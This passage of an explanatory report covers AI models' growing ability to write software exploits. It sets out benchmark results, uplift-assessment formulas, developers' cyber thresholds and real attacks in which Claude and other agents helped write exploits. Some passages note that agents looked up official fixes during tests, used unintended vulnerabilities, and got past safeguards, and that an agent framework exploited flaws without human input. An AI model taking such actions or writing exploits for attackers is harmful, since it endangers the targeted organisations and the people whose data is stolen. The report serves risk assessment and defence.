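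Scores like these depend heavily on the test rules. In earlier runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. After finding that agents had looked up official fixes and even an original triggering input, Lee and colleagues repeated the Linux tests offline, and GPT-5.5 solved 106. The earlier runs had also given the agents administrator rights. When the researchers replayed 73 of GPT-5.5's successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, 49 failed without those rights. Under the corrected rules, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 tasks of this type, which suggests that those failures reflected a fault in the test more than a limit of the model.

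The agents also came across two previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them, but the researchers themselves turned the crash into a full exploit.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do this last step much more often. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment with vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. It came close on another 29 attempts, gaining control of the processor's registers. The 181 are successful attempts, not separate vulnerabilities. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine by itself, and an attack on the full browser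 would have to get past further defences.

Another test measured how serious a failure the models could cause in about 1,000 open-source projects, on a scale from a simple crash to full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the middle of the scale once. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

Mythos Preview could also begin without a description. Carlini and colleagues asked it to find vulnerabilities in current software, and they report that it found and exploited unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a remote attack in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had exploited only one of 15 vulnerabilities without a description. But Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for one flaw in software that runs virtual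 machines, although it could use the flaw to cause damage.

Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The CodeBERT researchers had to collect exploit code line by line, while Anthropic seems to have got a model that is much better at writing exploits largely as a by-product of those improvements.

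Outsiders could not check much of this at first, because more than 99% of the newly found vulnerabilities had no fix yet and Anthropic kept the details secret. The company also gave only a limited group of partners access to the model. Some observers thought the claims were exaggerated, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, later explained that some of these observers had been discussing an earlier version of the model. Many of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models. After the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested the April version and harder benchmarks appeared, Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities was real.

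### Tests that require a working exploit

Two of these harder benchmarks appeared in May 2026. *ExploitBench* (2026) is by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley; Brumley had also worked on the patch-based system of 2008 and on AEG. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the agent gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch. The benchmark divides the path from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses into 16 capabilities, and software checks each one. It repeats the important checks with different memory layouts, so an exploit that works only by luck on one layout fails.

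According to Cheng and colleagues, who ran the Claude models for the benchmark, all the models could reach or trigger the vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so in the standard setup, although one did twice when run with its own company's software. For one vulnerability, the known public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

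*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 520 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, an agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to read a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second agent checks that the first used the intended vulnerability.

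This test clearly reaches the fifth level of evidence, a working exploit against a vulnerable target, but the main runs had common defences switched off. The researchers then repeated each model's successful tasks with those defences on:

| Model | Successes out of 898, defences off | Still successful, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
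| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, or 17.5% of the total, and 45 of those attacks, or 5% of the total, still worked against the defences. Decades-old protections, such as randomly shuffling memory addresses, still stopped most of the attacks. Both rates are far below GPT-4's 87% in 2024, but Mythos Preview's tasks were far harder. Most of GPT-4's targets were websites, where an attack rarely requires control of a program's memory.

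The highest achievable percentage is also unknown. Some of the 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues have no complete list of those that are possible. Together, the models exploited 239, counting longer runs by two of the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, often because it quickly judged a vulnerability to be unexploitable and gave up. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after its first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours.

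In another 69 runs by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5, the agent reached the secret through a different vulnerability from the one in the description, usually because it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. These runs do not count as successes on the benchmark, although a real attacker would consider them successful.

### From a security patch to an exploit

Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that a patch can serve in place of a written description. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could use patches, starting with 18 recent ones for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model got the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but no explanation of the flaw.

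Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. The target was the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, as in Anthropic's April test.

The researchers then used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Microsoft had released these patches after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. Several models could crash Windows, and Mythos Preview did so through 18 of the 21 flaws. Only Mythos Preview went beyond crashes, writing eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

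Mythos Preview was slower than the automatic system of 2008, but it was not limited to patches that add a missing check.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". Their experiment does not quite show this, because specialists had prepared the test machines, reconstructed readable code from the Windows programs and built the tools that confirmed each success. The researchers also note that a real attack still requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Their claim about speed is well supported, though. The model needed only hours, while Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organisation.

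### Later models

Scores rose quickly over the summer of 2026. The table compares the best results in the original papers with those that OpenAI published in September for GPT-6 Astra and the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | Best result in May 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 58.4% (GPT-5.5) | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | full control in 21 of 41 cases (Mythos Preview) | 78.5% | 100% |
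| ExploitGym | 17.5% (Mythos Preview) | 30.3% | 42.4% |

The last two columns are easier to compare with each other than with the first, because the test conditions changed. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of ExploitGym in the original paper, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, a news report from June 2026, gives 25.95% for the same model. The ExploitBench scores were also calculated in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% must be an average over several runs or over the 16 capabilities, because no whole number of cases out of 41 gives that percentage.

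Models may also have read about old vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Both did much worse than on the original, so familiarity probably contributed to the perfect score, although the new vulnerabilities may also be harder or the scoring stricter. The gap between the two models remained large, which suggests that the newer one really had improved. During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities.

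In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it did far better than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5. OpenAI lists the related Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

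OpenAI obtained its ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The version of GPT-6 Astra released in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Without those safeguards, the model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without step-by-step human help, either find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

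In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted vulnerabilities and no set route to a solution. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

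## How is the risk of misuse assessed?

To assess the risk of misuse, researchers and AI companies estimate how much more harm attackers could do with a tool than without it. They start from marginal uplift, which is what the tool adds to an attacker's ability beyond what is already available. For a given attacker and goal,

U = P(success with the tool) − P(success with the best alternative).

Uplift is measured against the attacker's best alternative to the tool, which could be a public database of exploits, a hired expert or another AI model. If a beginner would succeed in 4% of attempts with public exploits and in 10% with the tool, the uplift is 6 percentage points. Uplift is almost zero when an equally good tool is free to download, however capable the new one is, but it can be large even for a mediocre tool if attackers had nothing before.

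### Beyond the chance of success

U describes a single attempt by one kind of attacker. The damage also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much harm each success does. For one kind of attacker, the extra harm per year is roughly

ΔH = N₁a₁p₁h₁ − N₀a₀p₀h₀,

where N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the tool and 0 for the world without it, so U is p₁ − p₀.

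Suppose a tool leaves each attempt's chance of success at 10% but makes attempts take so little effort that the same attackers make ten times as many. The number of successful attacks rises tenfold even though U is zero. A tool can also raise N by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried.

Speed matters because an exploit has fewer targets once devices are patched. Microsoft typically offers a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices within seven days, so an attacker who takes the median 22 days to write an exploit finishes after nearly all devices have had the chance to install it. An attacker who takes half a day finishes before most devices have had that chance, and so has far more targets even if the two exploits are equally good.

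Defenders can lower p₁ by using the same tools. A company that uses a model to find and fix its own flaws removes those targets for every attacker. Restrictions on a model can therefore do harm as well as good, and an assessment that counts only what attackers lose would make almost any restriction look worthwhile. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on GPT-6 Astra would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to close vulnerabilities.

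### Attack phases and types of attacker

A single figure for uplift can hide large differences, since a criminal gang and a curious teenager need different kinds of help. The Atlantic Council's think-tank report *Hacking with AI* (2024) therefore breaks down whether generative AI can help hackers by phase of attack and type of attacker. For each combination, an assessor can ask what the attacker lacks and whether the tool provides it.

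The invented figures below show why this division is useful. They cover three phases and two attackers, and the tool helps only with writing the exploit.

| Phase | Beginner without tool | Beginner with tool | Expert without tool | Expert with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target with a known flaw | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Write a working exploit | 5% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Deliver it undetected | 25% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
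| Whole attack | 1% | 16% | 58% | 68% |

The attack fails if any phase fails, so each figure in the last row is the product of the three above it. The tool makes the beginner 16 times as likely to succeed, and the expert only 1.2 times as likely. In percentage points, however, the uplifts are much closer, at 15 and about 11. Which uplift matters more depends on how many attackers of each type there are and what they attack. A few experts inside a power company's network could do more damage than a large number of beginners.

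The other phases also limit what the tool can do. Even if it wrote a perfect exploit every time, the beginner would succeed in only 20% of attempts, because delivery would still fail three times out of four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends a similar approach. It advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It then advises them to look for bottlenecks where AI help would be necessary or a major advantage.

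The evidence on exploit writing has changed a great deal since the Atlantic Council published its report in February 2024. That year, GPT-4 could rarely exploit a flaw without a description of it, but by 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. An agent that carries out several phases in a row may help a beginner more than separate estimates for each phase would suggest, because the beginner no longer has to know how the phases fit together.

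Types of attacker are also less distinct than they were, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training obtained a complete exploit overnight. These experiments provide less evidence about the other phases of an attack, such as delivering the exploit undetected.

### How developers set thresholds

Nobody has reliable values for most of the terms in ΔH. AI companies instead define thresholds of ability in advance and decide which precautions each one requires. For cyber attacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none.

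| Threshold | What triggers it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards against misuse before release, strong security for the model, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
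| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or carries out new kinds of attack | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and an acceptable remaining risk before external release, with a recommended level of security against theft |
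| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No precautions tied to one |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, while Google's describes how much it helps attackers. OpenAI's are easier to test, although words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. Google's is closer to ΔH, but no benchmark measures it directly, and the definition gives no figure for how much uplift is enough. Google runs tests for specific threats and sets alert thresholds meant to catch a model before it reaches the full level.

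Google's security recommendation also depends on a forecast that automated defence and society's adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. Google expects that well-resourced states might want a model at this level, but it recommends protection mainly against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, because the harm to innovation from stronger security would probably outweigh the benefit. This may be right, but it depends on how fast defenders adapt.

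Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber abilities. The company must assess at least those three threats in its regular risk reports and may include others. It limited access to Mythos Preview even without a cyber threshold, but its current thresholds would not require it to limit access to a later model because of that model's cyber abilities.

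### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can greatly change the assessed risk. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Comparison with fixed baselines like these shows how much AI as a whole has added to the risk.

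An attacker choosing a tool today would compare the model with other current models. If five companies release equally capable models one after another, each of the last four can truthfully say that its release added almost nothing by this comparison, even though attackers are much better equipped than they were before the first release.

All three developers leave some room for this argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

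If the argument plays a major role in a decision at Anthropic, both its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Google may argue that its release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It attaches fewer conditions to this argument than the other two do, so its framework would do the least to stop companies from lowering their standards together.

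### OpenAI's thresholds in practice

Between August and November 2025, the scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% to 76%. That December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold.

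On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model broadly two days later, with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what counts as a halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued some Astra training and testing under stricter controls.

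In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work. The threshold evidently changed what the company did, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to continue.

### What each kind of test can show

Benchmarks test the model without an attacker. Researchers can repeat them easily, so they are useful for comparing models and for early warnings. But the results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon counted how many of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges the model solved in a single response, though a real attacker could try many times.

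OpenAI plans its tests around versions of a model that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. A high benchmark score doesn't show that an attack would succeed in practice, because the benchmark's targets are set up in advance, while a real organisation may notice the attack and respond.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up a promising failure and judge whether an obstacle would stop a real attacker. OpenAI uses expert red-teaming to check its automated results. But an expert may repair a flawed exploit that would leave a beginner stuck, so this method is a poor measure of how much the model helps beginners.

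A controlled study can estimate U directly. Researchers give similar people the same tasks and decide at random who may use the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several studies of uplift from research on biological and other weapons of mass destruction:

| Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 red-team groups, 2024 | AI and the web compared with the web alone | No significant uplift |
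| 30 experts, 2024 | Controlled trial with Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| 57 novices, 2026 | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 153 novices, 2026 | Laboratory work | No significant uplift on the main measure, modest benefit on intermediate steps |

The two studies from 2026 may both be right, because a model can explain a laboratory procedure without giving someone the manual skill to carry it out. Exploit writing is more like the computer tasks, so the larger uplift may be the better guide to that phase of an attack, though not to the whole attack.

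*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared its 57 novices with experts and with AI models working alone. If a model does better alone than with a novice, the weaker result is partly due to how the novice used it.

The ratio of 4.16 does not give U by itself. If novices alone were right 5% of the time, the uplift would be about 16 percentage points, but if they were right 20% of the time, it would be about 63 points.

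A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may have missed a real effect because it had too few participants. Suppose a model doubled people's chance of success from 5% to 10%. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. Splitting 153 people evenly would put fewer than 80 in each group.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed people using AI at an in-person capture-the-flag contest. Experts wrote more detailed prompts and used them more effectively, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This suggests that skill still matters when people work with AI, but because both groups used AI, the comparison cannot show how much it helped either one. The finding may also apply less to newer agents that need only a short instruction.

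Anthropic's overnight exploit suggests that such agents can help people without security training, but it is an anecdote with no comparison group. The comparison below therefore uses estimates of a beginner's chance of success with and without each of the two tools.

### Two tools compared

The same questions give very different answers for *EVIL*, which translates more or less line by line, and for a current model that can build a working exploit from a description of a vulnerability:

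| Question | *EVIL* | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Mainly people who can already design shellcode | Experts, and probably people with much less training |
| What is the best alternative? | Public shellcode, textbooks and search engines | A human expert, another model or a public exploit if there is one |
| What does it add? | Individual lines, often with mistakes, and no way into the target | A working exploit that many users could not have written |
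| How much faster or cheaper is it? | It may save time on individual lines | Hours instead of weeks, at about $2,000 per Windows exploit in one test |
| Can it work at scale? | Hardly, because a person has to describe and check the code | Yes, because many agents can work at once with little supervision |
| What do defenders gain? | Some help with writing test code | A way to find serious flaws and show which ones need fixing first |
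| Would it reach OpenAI's High threshold? | No | Yes for the strongest, and GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical |

The case that *EVIL* posed little risk is strong because attackers already had an easier option. An attacker who needed ordinary shellcode could copy a finished program from the public databases that supplied much of the training data, instead of describing a new one and correcting the model's mistakes. A skilled attacker who wanted unfamiliar code to avoid antivirus software might have gained more, but also had the least need for the model.

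*EVIL* probably provided little uplift even in 2021. It must provide close to none now, because general-purpose models do far more.

For a current model, the uplift depends much more on the baseline. It is clearly large compared with the tools of 2021, but it could be close to zero compared with an equally capable hosted model, which users can reach only through its provider's service. If all such models refuse to help, the best alternative may be an open-weight model. In May 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, so unrestricted access to Mythos Preview would have provided a large uplift.

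Safeguards then reduce the uplift by an uncertain amount. Let s be the chance that an attacker gets past them, and suppose that an attacker who fails uses the best alternative instead. The chance of success is then sp₁ + (1 − s)p₀. Subtracting p₀ gives

U with safeguards = s(p₁ − p₀).

With the beginner's invented uplift of 15 percentage points from the earlier table, the result is 0.3 points if s is 2% and 7.5 points if s is 50%, so uncertainty about s can change the result by a factor of 25. The value of s may also change over time, since one person who finds a way past the safeguards can tell others.

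Some inputs to a risk assessment are measured, such as success rates on prepared targets and the cost of each exploit. Assessors mostly have to guess how many people would attack, how often they would try, how much damage they would do, and how quickly defenders would find and fix the same flaws.

These guesses hardly matter for *EVIL*, because a tiny uplift multiplied by any plausible number of attackers is still a small risk. They can decide the result for a current model, though. Two people who accept every benchmark score could still disagree about whether to release the model if one expects most organisations to install patches within a day and the other expects it to take a month.

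## Has AI-written exploit code been used in real attacks?

Yes. In the clearest public case, from spring 2026, an attacker used an exploit that Anthropic's Claude had helped write, and it worked on at least four websites. Anthropic and Google have described several more cases. It is much harder to tell whether the attackers could have got the same exploits without AI.

### Three claims

Discussions of AI and cyber attacks often conflate three claims: that attackers use AI, that they use it to write exploits, and that those exploits would not have existed without it. A criminal who has a chatbot write a fraudulent email is using AI, but not to write an exploit. Even when an exploit does come from a model, the attacker might otherwise have written it, copied it or paid someone for it. The third claim concerns marginal uplift, so it requires a comparison with what the same attacker would have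 done without the model.

Plenty of evidence shows that attackers use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. Of these, 574 (69%) used AI to develop tools for attacks, and 560 of those 574 developed malware.

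Malware is harmful software that an attacker can install without exploiting a vulnerability, for example by using a stolen password or tricking someone. The 69% is therefore not the share of attackers who wrote exploits. It also doesn't represent all attackers who use AI, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to classify.

They also found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

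### What governments have reported

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This was a forecast, but the official statements that autumn were about attacks already under way.

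On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack and that their developers originally meant for penetration testers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

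The NCSC wrote that the agents' tools offer no new capability, but also that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the individual tools are ordinary and the improvement comes from running them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The agency attributes the low cost mainly to the wide availability of the frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegally resold access to hosted ones.

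Attackers reportedly used ARTEX, the framework getting the most attention, to compromise the European Commission in October. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, including against government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not identify the agencies targeted or the people responsible. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

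According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the warning, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. The summary also cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so the count measures how widely the tool had spread, not the number of attacks.

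These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI both to prepare for attacks and to carry them out. They are weaker evidence that AI writes exploits, because an AI agent can break in with a stolen password or an exploit someone else published.

### Cases in which AI helped write exploits

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the case of the four websites. Anthropic's threat intelligence team saw a single French-speaking activist, whom it calls GTG-50029, using Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist used Claude to write and debug the exploit, which took advantage of a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites.

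The attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors), and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The exploit did not cause all of this, because the attacker also got in by other means.

The same report describes a larger operation, GTG-10007, in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. They set up agents to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits around the clock. The agents produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices, and the group tried to break into the same kinds of devices at government organisations in several countries.

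The group stole student data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and it reached a retailer's live systems. Some of its intrusions began with automated exploitation and others with weak or stolen passwords, so it is unclear which of these victims, if any, it reached with an exploit Claude wrote.

In May 2026, Google announced that it had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case it had found. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. As far as Google could tell, its own model was not involved. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* attributes the exploit to a prominent cybercrime group. The target was a widely used open-source tool for managing computer systems, so many organisations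 could have been affected. Google writes in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that the group planned a wide-scale attack, which the company's discovery "may have prevented".

In November, Google reported a case with less human involvement. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found a framework that exploited vulnerabilities without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Patches for these vulnerabilities were already available, so only organisations that had not installed them were at risk. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, also reports that the framework was used in real attacks.

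An earlier example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted and made public in November 2025. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues write that Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server and then moved through the victim's network, while people set the overall direction. In its own account, Anthropic lists "producing exploit code" among the tasks that attackers can now give to AI.

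AI can also do a lot of damage without writing an exploit. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. In one, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic argues that AI's help throughout an attack is more dangerous than its ability to write exploits. The company's cases support this view, but it chose them because they were notable, so they cannot show how common each kind of attack is.

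### Would the exploits have existed anyway?

The table sorts the evidence by the three claims.

| Evidence | Attackers used AI | AI helped write an exploit | The exploit depended on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 832 banned accounts | Yes | Not shown by the totals | Not shown |
| NCSC and FBI warnings | Yes | Not shown by the warnings alone | Not shown |
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
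| GTG-50029 | Yes | Yes, and it worked on at least four websites | Plausible |
| GTG-10007 | Yes | Yes, and the group tried to break into similar devices | Plausible for some of them |
| Google's case, May 2026 | Yes | Google believes so | Unknown |
| Google's case, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, in real attacks | Unknown |

The GTG-50029 case is probably the best candidate for an exploit that would not have existed without AI. The flaw was undocumented, so the attacker probably had no public exploit to copy, and one person was handling 42 targets. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI giving low-level activists the abilities of an advanced group. But nobody outside the operation knows what this person could have written without AI.

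The members of GTG-10007 were not beginners. Two were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. They might well have written some of the exploits without AI, but they would have struggled to match the pace of their AI agents, which found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month in one line of work. AI may therefore have increased the number of exploits the group produced.

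The NCSC and Anthropic agree that the attacks they have seen are of familiar kinds. This is evidence against the idea that AI has invented new forms of attack, but weak evidence on whether a particular exploit would have existed without it. A familiar kind of attack can still require a new exploit. Programmers have been making the same types of mistake for decades, and exploiting each new instance takes code that fits the particular program.

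AI can also lead to new attacks using exploits it did not write. If an exploit is already public but attackers never had time to try it on small organisations, an AI agent that tries it on everyone will create new victims. Anthropic similarly writes that cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets worthwhile.

### Twice as many vulnerabilities, the same share exploited

Figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reported by the news site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, show that the share of known vulnerabilities exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4%. One might expect that share to grow if AI were producing large numbers of usable exploits. The public record had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

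A steady share of a larger total is still a larger number. If N is the number of recorded vulnerabilities and s is the share that attackers exploit, the number of exploited vulnerabilities is

E = sN.

With round figures of 50,000 vulnerabilities in one year and 100,000 in the next, a share of 1.4% gives 700 exploited vulnerabilities and then 1,400. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number to stay at 700.

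The share could well have fallen. If attackers could write only a fixed number of exploits a year, a large increase in new vulnerabilities would have left most of them unexploited. The steady share suggests that attackers kept up, and AI is one possible reason. Another is that they had more easy flaws to choose from. The figures do not show who or what wrote each exploit, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

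They also count vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so a flaw that one criminal uses once counts as much as one that thousands use every day. The count for 2026 may still rise, since some exploitation is discovered only months later.

This may help explain an apparent conflict with the British officials. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities, but VulnCheck's steady share implies one. The officials may have been referring to the number of attacks, or relying on earlier data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, had already found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

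### The CodeBERT-era models

None of the attacks described here has a known link to CodeBERT, to systems such as *EVIL* and ExploitGen, or to their datasets. Anthropic's cases involve Claude, which is far more capable.

This absence of evidence is by itself little reason to think that attackers haven't used such a model, because its use would be very hard to detect. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but an attacker could run a small model like CodeBERT on a private computer, where no company would see the requests. The output would not reveal the model's use either, because much of the training data came from public shellcode. A familiar line of assembly in an attack could have come from the original database, a research dataset or a model. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that even in Google's case of May 2026, nobody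 had identified the specific model.

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change an estimate. If nobody would report a use that never happened, then

odds of use after silence = odds before × (1 − d),

where d is the chance that real use would have become public. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that an attacker once used one of these models. If d is 5%, silence lowers the probability only to about 9.5%. If d were 80%, as it might be for heavy use of a closely monitored service, the probability would fall to about 2%.

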